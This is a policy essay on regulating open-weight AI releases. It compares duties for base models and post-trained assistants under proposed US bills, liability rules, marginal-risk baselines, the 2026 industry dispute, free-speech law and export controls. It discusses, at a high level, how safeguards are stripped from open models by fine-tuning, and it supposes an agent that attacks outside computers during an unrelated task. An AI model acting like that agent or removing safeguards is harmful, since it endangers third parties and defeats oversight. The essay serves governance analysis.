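| MONITOR Act | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff on 3 December | Government approval | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft released on 2 December by Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer | Government safety standards, with power to block a release | Government evaluators inside the companies |

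The revised FRONTIER Act also treats state law differently. According to the summary by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the July version would have stopped states from imposing their own duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and was aimed at laws such as SB 53. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three current proposals overrides stronger state laws. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling". A developer could therefore have to apply a federal definition of a model alongside several state ones.

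Definitions matter more under these proposals than under a transparency law such as SB 53, where the public loses a report if a base model isn't covered. If the MONITOR Act doesn't cover a base model, a developer could publish it without the approval that the assistant would need. The base model in the worked example would probably not be covered if a future law keeps the July definition of a frontier model. A developer might then publish the base model while waiting for a decision on the assistant.

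Approval also raises the question of which version evaluators should test. They can learn little from an assistant's refusals about the base model, or about the assistant itself once its weights are public. This is a reason to test a version with its safeguards removed as well, rather than to skip the review. Some people consider reviewing open-weight models pointless because bad actors will use a different version from the one the government tested. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* rejects this view, partly because people can also remove safeguards from hosted models through fine-tuning, though hosts have more ways to prevent this than publishers of weights do.

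The SAFE AI Act would go furthest in testing because it covers models before internal as well as external use. Evaluators could examine a helpful-only version or a base checkpoint that the company uses itself but never publishes. Someone would still have to decide when internal use begins. Letting a base checkpoint write code or run experiments is clearly use, but only training it further may not be use in the ordinary sense. Hashim and colleagues consider timing the proposal's biggest problem because most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

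### Liability for modified models

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for harm in some cases. Hashim and colleagues describe this as liability for unintended actions that "their models take against third-parties". The simplest case is a company's own agent that breaks into another organisation's computers during an unrelated task. Neither the company nor the user intended the attack, and the company trained the version that carried it out.

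Liability is harder to assign if a customer downloads a base model and trains it to act as an agent, because much of the agent's behaviour comes from that training and the tools the customer connects. If the agent then attacks someone, the original developer could say that the customer created the fault, and the customer could reply that the tendency was already in the pretrained weights. Experiments by Tice and colleagues suggest that the customer might sometimes be right.

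Liability for unintended actions would not obviously cover someone who removes an assistant's refusals and uses it to write malware, because that person intended the attack. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the proposal therefore does not make the publisher of open weights liable for every crime committed with a modified copy. It could plausibly discourage developers from publishing weights for agents, though, since they cannot recall a faulty agent.

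Trahan has proposed a separate liability bill, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). To establish who is responsible for harm from a modified model, the injured person would still need to show whether it came from the original weights, the later training or the way someone used the model. With an open base model, three different parties may have contributed, and the one that did the later training may be anonymous.

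## Whether duties should follow the worst case or ordinary use

The American proposals leave it unclear who should be responsible for harm from a modified model. Premise 3 concerns a more basic question, whether the law should consider modified models at all. Under this premise, duties should depend on what people can make the model do once they have the weights, not on how it behaves by default.

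### Two views of the danger

The worst-case view holds that developers deciding whether to publish weights should assume the most harmful use that someone could realistically manage. They can't recall the weights later, so they have to get the decision right the first time.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), who work for Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, which publishes the weights of its GLM models, set out this position in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They would judge a release by what a well-resourced actor could extract through fine-tuning, and would set the danger threshold lower for published weights than for a hosted model. They would allow some releases only in stages. Vetted security partners tested GLM-5.3 first, other users then got hosted access, and the weights were published last.

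The argument for basing duties on ordinary use is that most users of an open model run the official version or an app built on it, so its default behaviour matters most for them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that accidental harms, such as bad health advice or help with a suicide attempt, probably grow with the number of users.

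People who hold this view often add that most harm comes from unmodified models. That is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it, and there is evidence against it for at least one serious harm. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that modified open-weight image models had become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

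The two views can be compared by writing the expected harm from publishing checkpoint c as a sum over groups of users:

E(c) = N₁h₁(c) + N₂h₂(c) + …,

where N is the number of people in a group and h(c) is the average harm each of them does with that checkpoint, given their skill and budget. Suppose a million ordinary users each do 0.001 units of harm, for a total of 1,000. Ten funded groups each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster of a million units, which adds 10,000. The worst case then dominates. If the chance is 1 in 100,000 instead, the groups add only 100, and ordinary use dominates. These numbers are invented, but the real chance of a disaster is probably uncertain enough to allow either result.

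Other defences also affect h. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* objects to treating safeguards in the model as a "silver bullet", because social media platforms, security companies and sellers of dangerous materials can also stop misuse before it harms anyone. A forum post that argues for withholding very capable models, *when is it important that open weight models aren't released*, agrees that better screening of DNA orders would reduce the danger. It predicts many deaths from such releases because those defences are not yet in place. So the dispute is partly about the state of biodefence rather than about models.

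### Whose worst case

A worst-case rule must specify the attacker's budget, b. Someone with an unlimited budget could train a model from scratch, so R(c, b) would be the same for every checkpoint and releasing one would make no difference. Someone with no budget gets only the default behaviour. Premise 3 is therefore incomplete until the law sets a value for b.

Developers rarely choose clearly between the worst case and ordinary use. Zhang (2026) compared the safety policies of twelve developers in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. The start-up Magic described its attacker as a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Others wrote only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced", and a few described no attacker. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had published little on the subject.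 Zhang also asks whether an evaluator should allow five attempts at a task or a hundred. This matters especially for a base model, whose score can depend heavily on the number of attempts.

Tse and colleagues divide potential attackers into four tiers: ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers with one machine, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to the original developer's. They stress that the tiers interact, because a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and pass the model on to people who could not have removed them. Three examples show where the choice of checkpoint changes the outcome.

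### A careless app builder

Suppose someone builds a homework app for teenagers and checks only that it answers homework questions. If they start from the post-trained assistant, the app will probably keep most of its restraint, as most of the small derivatives that Han and Takahashi tested did. If they start from the base model, they will soon notice that it rambles and may fine-tune it on ordinary questions and answers. This makes it useful but doesn't teach it how to respond to a teenager who mentions self-harm.

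The type of checkpoint makes a large difference for careless builders. Few are likely to choose a base model when a working assistant is available, but they have no choice if the developer publishes only the base. They may also pick the base by mistake if its model card describes it as a chat model, as the Apertus 1.0 base model's card did. A clear warning and a safer alternative would help these builders. They don't want to get around either, so the ease of removing safety training hardly matters for them.

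### A lone offender with little skill

An offender who can't modify a model can download one that somebody else has modified. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026 whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards. Other people had repackaged them into 8,164 compressed copies that are easier to run. The researchers also found 1,643 applications that used or recommended such models, and judged a quarter of these applications explicitly malicious. These are counts of uploads, many of which may have few users.

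If the developer has published the assistant, the offender can probably soon find a copy with its safeguards removed, and the base model adds almost nothing to what they can do. If only the base model is public, the offender needs a prompt that someone has shared, or has to wait for someone to upload a finished assistant. That wait is probably short for a popular model and could be long for an obscure one.

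Some offenders will never look for a copy stripped of its safeguards. Williams and colleagues note that a bad actor may use a better-known model because they don't know which one is riskiest or find it difficult to switch. Refusals in a famous official model would stop some of these people. Hosting sites can also delete stripped models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such deletion as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. But 10a Labs found that copies remain on other accounts and sites after the original disappears.

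The evidence on how much assistants help novices is better than the evidence on how much base models do. Zhang describes a March 2026 trial in which novices using several leading models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, were about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks as novices with only internet search. All the models named were assistants. A similar trial with an added base-model group would test premise 2 directly, though it would still measure knowledge rather than the ability to make a weapon.

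### A funded group

Refusals are no obstacle to a funded group like the attacker that Wallace and colleagues imagined. If both checkpoints are public, such a group will normally remove the refusals from the post-trained one rather than use the pretrained one.

If the developer released only the base model, the group would have to do more work, mainly for long tasks that use tools. In the worked example for the American laws, post-training alone would cost about $40 million, far more than the seven-figure computing budget Wallace and colleagues assumed. The group could save money by training on another model's solutions, though the result might be less reliable than the developer's assistant.

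Withholding the assistant would therefore slow this group down until someone else published a good assistant built on the same base model. The delay matters most for the largest models, since Tse and colleagues expect their misuse to come mainly from well-resourced actors, who can afford to run and fine-tune them.

The choice of checkpoint thus makes the clearest difference to the builder, who means no harm. Premise 3 holds up well for duties aimed at severe misuse, provided the law specifies whose misuse it covers, but it is a poor guide for duties aimed at accidents because those depend on default behaviour.

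### Marginal risk and the 2024 NTIA report

A dangerous capability may add little danger if people already have it. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues developed this idea for open models in a 2024 paper, and Open Source Initiative's *New risk assessment framework offers clarity for open AI models* recommends it for understanding why the added risk is sometimes low. The US government adopted a similar approach that July in NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), which counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions.

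- Open weights make the risk greater than it would be with closed weights.
- The risk is greater than the risk from other technologies, such as search engines, and from AI models too small to meet the report's definition.
- Future releases would add the risk to what people can already do with published weights.

NTIA warned that distributing an unsafe system is not wise just because equally unsafe ones already exist. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and recommended that the government monitor the risks. It also recognised that researchers do most of their work on models after release, so evidence for restricting a model might come too late to help.

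Part of NTIA's 2024 assessment is now out of date. NTIA wrote that no current model helped more with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than information on the internet did. The novices' results in the 2026 trial make that claim hard to maintain for biological knowledge.

The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) described a high-level consensus that openness should be judged by this added risk. Wallace and colleagues gave the comparison more weight for gpt-oss than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because a developer can do so little after publishing weights. That could also be a reason to give the comparison less weight, since a developer who misjudges the baseline can't take the weights back.

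### A baseline that moves

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two ways to measure the risk a model adds. A developer can compare its model with a world without modern AI, for example one with only the technology of 2023, or with the most dangerous models already available. Under the second method, each release raises the baseline for the next. If ten successive releases each add 5% to the existing risk, each may look acceptable, but the total risk rises by 63%.

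Several writers reject the second method for this reason. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to make open releases depend on comparisons with earlier ones. A blog post, *marginal risk is bs*, adds that a developer can make each increase as small as it likes by taking smaller steps. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that counting the systems competitors are expected to build could let each company behave recklessly on the assumption that the others will.

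A fixed baseline avoids the creep, but over time it becomes less useful to a regulator judging what blocking a particular release would achieve. If ten equally capable models are already public, blocking an eleventh may prevent very little harm, even if the total risk is far too high. An absolute limit on risk doesn't solve this either, and Williams and colleagues note that absolute risk is harder to measure because catastrophes are rare.

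The moving baseline is a particular problem for two checkpoints of the same model. Suppose the expected harm from misuse is 10 units if neither checkpoint is public, 16 if only the base is public, and 20 if the assistant is public, with or without the base.

| Order of release | Added by the first release | Added by the second release | Total added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant, then base | 10 | 0 | 10 |
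| Base, then assistant | 6 | 4 | 10 |

If a regulator allowed each release to add at most 7 units, the developer could not publish the assistant first, but it could publish the base, wait for the baseline to rise, and then publish the assistant. Both releases would pass, even though together they would add more than the limit was meant to allow. To avoid this, the regulator would have to compare the whole family with the world as it was before the first release.

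### Arguments for different duties

The case for stricter duties on base models is that they have no built-in safeguards. They lack the refusals that would stop some people from misusing them, and a careless developer who builds on one has no existing safeguards to keep. The best reply is that refusals protect only against people who leave them in place. Anyone who removes them from a published assistant has a model about as dangerous as the base, so stricter tests for base models alone would miss that risk. The lack of safeguards does support better warnings on base models.

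Stability AI's *The AI Act should promote grassroots innovation in open models* gives a different reason for strictness. The company objected to a draft of the Act that treated powerful new base models and small fine-tuned improvements identically. It thought an independent researcher who shares a fine-tuned model should have lighter duties than a corporation that releases a powerful new base model. This is a good argument for distinguishing the original developer from people who make small changes later. It doesn't justify lighter duties for the same corporation's own assistant, because releasing the assistant makes the new capability public just as releasing the base model does.

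Others want lighter duties for base models because they are mainly research materials with few direct users. Built-in safeguards can also hinder legitimate work. The civil liberties group CDT (2024) told the NTIA that companies building on these models found that the guardrails made it harder to stress-test their applications and design their own safety checks.

But the number of direct users is a poor measure of a base model's effect, since one skilled user can turn it into an assistant for thousands of others. Tse and colleagues point out that an open release reaches every kind of actor at once and can't exclude any of them. A developer could instead give vetted researchers private access to a dangerous base model. This would preserve some of the research value, but not every outsider could repeat the work. The research argument is much stronger for a model too weak to be dangerous, but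 then light duties are probably appropriate for the assistant as well.

The third argument is that tuned models deserve stricter rules because they can do more. This is true of long tasks with tools, where the gap in ability is widest. But a law can be based on measured ability instead of a model's label. Yandex's base model had already trained on worked reasoning and tool use, so its label would understate its ability. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests after any material change in post-training methods, tool use or agent capabilities. A single rule based on such tests could place an assistant in a stricter class than its base model whenever the gap in ability was large enough to matter.

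### What each rule would reward

Identical duties for both kinds of checkpoint could weaken the incentive for safety training. If a model's refusals don't change its developer's legal obligations, a company that only publishes weights could skip the training, save money and avoid complaints about unnecessary refusals. Ordinary users would bear most of the harm. Companies that also sell a hosted assistant have less reason to skip the training, because they need it for their own product. Williams and colleagues also expect a reputation for safety to attract customers and staff.

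A law can classify pretrained and post-trained checkpoints the same way and still give credit for safety training elsewhere, roughly as the European rules do. Giving refusals much more credit than that would be a mistake for open weights. It would encourage developers to spend money on protection that attackers can remove for a few dollars, perhaps instead of on filtering the training data, which gives longer-lasting protection.

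Lighter duties for base models would create a larger loophole. A company could publish a powerful base model under the lighter rules and leave the tuning to others, who might each be too small to have duties. The public would have a capable assistant that nobody had fully tested. The company could still make money by selling its own assistant as a hosted service. In 2024, NTIA described this combination of an open base model and a closed consumer product.

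No developer is known to have done this to avoid regulation, and developers often have a commercial reason not to, because customers mostly want assistants. The incentive would be strongest for a company that wanted the goodwill of an open release without giving away its main product. Lighter duties for base models would also encourage developers to move reasoning and agent training into the final stage of pretraining, so that they could call a more capable model a base model.

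The loophole could also weaken safeguards at other companies. Williams and colleagues found in October 2025 that Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety policies allowed the companies to lower their safeguards if a competitor had a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI's policy required it to confirm rigorously that such a model existed and to remain more protective than the competitor. A powerful base model with no trained refusals could count as such a model, so one lightly regulated release might give other companies a reason to relax the safeguards on their assistants.

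Stricter duties for base models would be easy to avoid. A developer could fine-tune its base model on a few hundred refusals and publish the result as a post-trained model, though it would have nearly the same abilities and very little restraint. To prevent this, the law would need a minimum standard for safety training, and regulators would have to enforce it even though anyone who downloaded a model could undo that training. Some developers would stop publishing base models. Researchers would then lose a valuable resource, while most attackers would keep using post-trained models with the safety training removed.

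## Which duties to attach to the checkpoint, the model family and the modifier

Developers could easily exploit special rules for base models, whether lighter or stricter. But the duties on a release don't all have to attach to the same thing. The capabilities a skilled person could eventually get out of the weights are usually similar across a model family (a pretrained checkpoint and every version its developer makes from it). Default behaviour differs between checkpoints, and some harms depend mostly on what a downstream modifier does later. A duty should therefore attach to the family if what it covers hardly varies within the family, and to the individual checkpoint otherwise.

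### Testing and approval

Tests for dangerous capabilities belong to the family. A developer can run them once, on the strongest version that a realistic attacker could make from the checkpoints it plans to publish. If L is the highest acceptable level of reachable capability, the family passes when

max R(c, b) ≤ L,

where b is the attacker's budget and the maximum covers every checkpoint c in the planned release.

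The highest score will usually come from the assistant with its refusals removed, because it has the base model's knowledge as well as the ability added in post-training. Suppose the limit is 60, and after the attacker's work the stripped assistant scores 52 and the base 49. The developer can publish both. Another developer might have erased dangerous knowledge from its assistant during post-training, so that the assistant scores 45 and the base 66. That developer could publish only the assistant, provided the erasure withstood the attacker, and current erasure methods rarely do. The base would fail because of the dangerous knowledge it contains, not because it lacks refusals.

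The Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of an April 2024 workshop with GitHub, also gives the original developer the main responsibility for safety and misuse tests. Companies that adapt the model or build apps with it have a secondary role. This division is sensible because few small companies could run a serious biology evaluation, but a modifier that adds a lot of capability should still test the result.

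If a law requires approval before release, one decision could apply to every checkpoint that the tests covered. A single decision would also keep the developer from using one checkpoint to raise the baseline for the next.

### Documentation

Each checkpoint needs its own documentation, because readers want to know about the file they have downloaded. The developer can describe the pretraining data once and reuse the text, but has to explain for each checkpoint what further training it received and how it behaves. Incident reports should be collected for the whole model family, because a fault in one version may also exist in the others.

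Current practice falls well short of this. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim et al., 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Almost all (498) had a model card, but only 376 had safety-specific fields and only 106 mentioned an acceptable-use policy. The more popular models were no better documented than the less popular ones, and the content of a card depended mostly on who had made the model. The study relied partly on keyword searches, which probably overstate how informative the cards are, because a warning that a model "may generate harmful content" contains a safety term but hardly any information.

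Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card that covers a model's ancestry, the sources of its alignment, and its behaviour in safety tests. The card would be especially useful for modified models, because many were trained on another model's outputs and users can't tell which model's refusals or values they have picked up. For a base model, the alignment entry might simply be "no safety training", which a careless app builder needs to know. The developer of a base model like Yandex's, whose pretraining already includes reasoning and tool use, would have to disclose that too.

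Someone who anonymously uploads a stripped model has little reason to fill in the card honestly. Hosting sites could refuse uploads without a card, but they would struggle to check the answers. The card would be more useful for people who modify models in good faith.

### Default safeguards and security

A duty to train a model to refuse harmful requests makes sense only for versions meant for direct use. A base model with trained refusals would no longer be a base model, and researchers would lose their point of comparison. The developer of a base model can instead warn app builders, direct them to the assistant version and provide separate filters. The Partnership on AI gives the example of Llama Guard, a model Meta published to screen inputs and outputs. If a company turns the base model into a public product, the duty to add safeguards passes to that company.

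Developers could abuse this exception by labelling an ordinary chatbot "for research". Regulators should therefore check whether the model can hold a normal conversation without examples in the prompt or further training. If it can, it is fit for direct use, whatever its label.

Filtering the pretraining data is a safeguard for the whole family, because the assistant normally inherits the gaps in the base model's knowledge.

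When a developer publishes a checkpoint's weights, its duty to protect them from theft ends, but it must still protect its unpublished checkpoints. How much protection those need depends on what a thief would gain. Once an assistant's weights are public, stealing a helpful-only version gains a thief little, since anyone can remove the public version's refusals. But a private version is worth guarding if it still has the biology knowledge that the developer filtered out of the public one.

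### Liability

Liability is the hardest duty to assign, and evidence about model behaviour can't determine who should bear it. One workable starting point is to hold whoever introduced the fault liable. If an agent attacks a stranger's computers and the published weights would have done the same without modification, the original developer should be liable. If a company's fine-tuning removed the restraint that would have prevented the attack, the company should be liable, even if it removed the restraint by accident. The Partnership on AI recommends separating reckless use from deliberate misuse. Someone who removes a model's safeguards to commit a crime is plainly responsible for the crime.

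The modifier is often anonymous or has no money to compensate victims. Making the original developer pay for all harm would compensate more of them, but it might end open releases, including fairly harmless ones. A compromise would hold the developer liable when it skipped the model-family tests, ignored their results or published a misleading model card. Removing refusals is so predictable a modification that a developer who never tested for it could hardly claim not to have foreseen it.

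Developers can't reliably divide liability through their licences. Chae and colleagues found that 61.4% of the 500 models had permissive open-source licences, which leave little room for limits on use. Such licences also rest on copyright, and it is doubtful whether copyright covers weights. Legislators would have to write the division into law.

| Duty | Attaches to | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
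| Danger testing | Family | One set of tests on the strongest reachable version, updated if a later release could exceed it |
| Prior approval, if required | Family | One decision for all tested checkpoints |
| Documentation | Checkpoint | A separate card for each, with a shared account of pretraining |
| Incident reports | Family | The developer collects reports about all its versions |
| Data filtering | Family | Applied before or during pretraining |
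| Refusals and similar safeguards | Checkpoint meant for direct use | Passes to whoever turns a base model into a product |
| Security | Each unpublished checkpoint | Ends for a file when the developer publishes it |
| Liability | Developer and modifier | Depends on who introduced the fault and who neglected a duty |

### An assistant in January and its base model in July

Suppose a developer publishes an assistant in January and the base model behind it six months later. Before January, the developer tests the model family. If it already plans to release the base, the evaluators test both checkpoints. It then publishes the assistant with its own model card and keeps protecting the base from theft.

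Within weeks, other people will probably upload copies with the refusals removed. The developer doesn't need to repeat the tests for each copy, because it designed them on the assumption that someone would do this.

In July, the developer has to confirm that it hasn't trained the base any further and that new techniques haven't made the January results out of date. Suppose new techniques have raised the base from 49 to 63, above the limit of 60. If they have also raised the stripped assistant from 52 to 65, withholding the base would protect almost nobody, and the developer should warn the authorities about the assistant, which is already public. If the assistant has reached only 54, withholding the base would still deny attackers a more capable model.

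If the check raises no problem, the developer publishes the base model with a second card stating that the model has had no safety training. The developer doesn't have to add refusals. In total, it has produced one set of tests, a short update and two cards. Under the American texts, the July release might not require any report.

If a company fine-tunes a base model into a homework app and carelessly omits safeguards, the company is responsible for the omission. The base model's developer would share the blame if it had presented the model as a finished chatbot in the model card.

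Reversing the order would add work at the start, because the developer would have to post-train a version for the tests before publishing the base in January.

### Tiers, research access and a safe harbour

*Beyond the Binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposes a tiered system in which stronger evidence that a model is safe lets its developer release it more openly. Most models could stay open. If a model exceeded a risk threshold but had clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download its weights, much as biomedical databases such as UK Biobank vet their users. Other users could work with the model in a sandbox without holding its weights.

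These tiers depend on risk rather than training stage, so they fit a family-wide test well. They also need common standards, because a tier that binds only the cautious company achieves little. In 2025 Anthropic flagged its closed model Opus 4 as potentially risky for weapons development, while DeepSeek openly published a model that scored higher on general benchmarks. The two companies' tests weren't comparable, however.

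Restricting a base model to researchers achieves little once the assistant is public. It makes more sense when the base model contains dangerous knowledge that the assistant doesn't, or when no version is public yet. Even then, one leaked copy would end the restriction. A sandbox reduces the risk of leaks, but it may not let researchers inspect the weights or continue pretraining.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (October 2026) proposes an incentive for releasing more weights. Leading American labs want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. In return, Gupta, Fuller and Speer would have them publish "capable open-weight versions" on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations.

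The choice of checkpoint could determine how much the public benefits from this bargain. If a lab could meet its commitment with a base model, it might keep its useful assistant private, and most businesses would gain little. Publishing only an assistant would satisfy businesses but not researchers who study pretraining. The agreement could require both, with one evaluation covering the pair. A fixed schedule also puts pressure on the evaluators, so the agreement would have to let a lab whose model fails the test withhold it and keep the antitrust protection. Otherwise the lab would have a strong reason to want a lenient evaluator.

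### The 2026 dispute over open weights

In July 2026, the American AI industry argued publicly about whether Washington should restrict open models at all. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models that month. Kimi K3, an open Chinese model, had just come close to the leading American models, and some officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models.

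Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, responded on 24 July with Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argue that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They also argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outside scrutiny makes models safer. They concede that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions "are difficult to trace or reverse", but ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions".

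Masnick's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) says that OpenAI and Google signed the letter within days and that Nvidia put it together. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) credits Microsoft instead. By 3 August, the list of signatories on Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had more than 270 names, but not Anthropic's.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a statement published by the company that it had never advocated a ban. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and points out that banning American businesses from using them wouldn't stop criminals. He wants mandatory testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, as well as tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against industrial-scale distillation. Masnick counters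 in his headline that, for open models, Anthropic wants to ban "everything that makes them good".

Both sides have money at stake, but their arguments still deserve an answer on the merits. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Nvidia gains from every additional model that needs its chips.

The main factual disagreement is whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories have cybersecurity in mind, while Amodei worries most about biology, where he thinks a capable model might quickly help someone make a pandemic virus but a defence would take years. Both could be right about their own field, because a software company can often distribute a fix within days, much faster than anyone can vaccinate a population. This is a reason to set limits separately for each danger.

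Neither document distinguishes base models from assistants. Amodei's threshold depends on capability, so a family-wide test would satisfy it. The signatories welcome evaluation and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), but they want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". If this means only harms that have already happened, it conflicts with holding back a model because of a test result. But if a convincing test counts as a demonstration, the two positions are fairly close. Tech Policy Press takes a middle view, arguing that a ban would be a terrible idea but that open models should face the same duties to reduce risk as closed ones.

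### Limits from free-speech law

In the United States, the First Amendment may limit release rules. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) traces the issue to Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student who needed government permission to publish encryption code in the 1990s. A federal appeals court sided with him because cryptographers use source code, the human-readable form of a program, to exchange ideas. The court later withdrew its opinion, but other courts followed its reasoning.

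Rozenshtein thinks weights are different, because even experts cannot read them and their main use is to make a machine do something. Paradis (2024) disagrees in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*. He argues that a language model encodes human speech that its developers chose and arranged, much as an editor does, so a law against publishing it must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. This argument applies to a base model at least as well as to an assistant, since most of the selection happens before pretraining.

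A gun case has since made the question more pressing. Defense Distributed (2026), which publishes files for 3D-printing a working pistol, challenged a New Jersey law that restricts their distribution. In February 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the First Amendment covers some code but does not cover purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use. In August the company asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that the appeals courts now disagree.

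Under the Third Circuit's test, the purpose of a release could matter. A university that publishes base weights with a paper so that others can check its findings has a better claim to expressive use than a company that distributes an assistant as a product. The claim might still fail because nobody can read the weights. But the test could lead courts to treat the two checkpoints differently without any legislator having chosen that.

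The type of duty also affects the First Amendment risk. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, which Rozenshtein wrote with Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield, defends limits based on what weights can do rather than what they express. The three expect courts to ask only whether such a limit serves a substantial interest and burdens no more speech than necessary. A family-wide danger test fits that standard fairly well, but a blanket restriction on base models fits it badly because it would burden harmless research while attackers went on using assistants stripped of their safeguards. A list of topics that every model must refuse would be riskier still, since it comes close to regulating content.

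Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights are speech but would still build First Amendment protections into any licensing system. For an approval process, these could include clear criteria, a deadline for the decision and a right to go to court.

### Limits from export controls

Export controls become much weaker once weights are public. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that American export rules exempt widely disseminated software. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a January 2025 rule that would have controlled some closed weights but excluded published ones. The Trump administration withdrew that rule in May 2025.

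In June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give foreigners access to two hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to Khawam's Harvard essay *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). Khawam finds the order's legal basis uncertain because someone who chats with a model never receives its weights. Handing over the weights is probably a release of technology under the export rules.

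So the government's power is probably strongest over private transfers of secret weights. In the earlier example, if the government had placed controls on the base model, sending it to a foreign laboratory in March could require a licence. From July, anyone abroad could download the same file, and the exemption would probably apply. Publishing the assistant in January wouldn't clearly have exempted the base model, which was still secret.

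A licensing requirement for open releases would be a blunt tool, and it would have to take effect before publication. Just Security warns that it would force developers to check their users' identities, which would end open access, and would do little to prevent domestic misuse. It would also leave foreign developers free to publish their own weights. Amodei prefers controls on chips, which apply earlier, while a developer is still trying to train the model.
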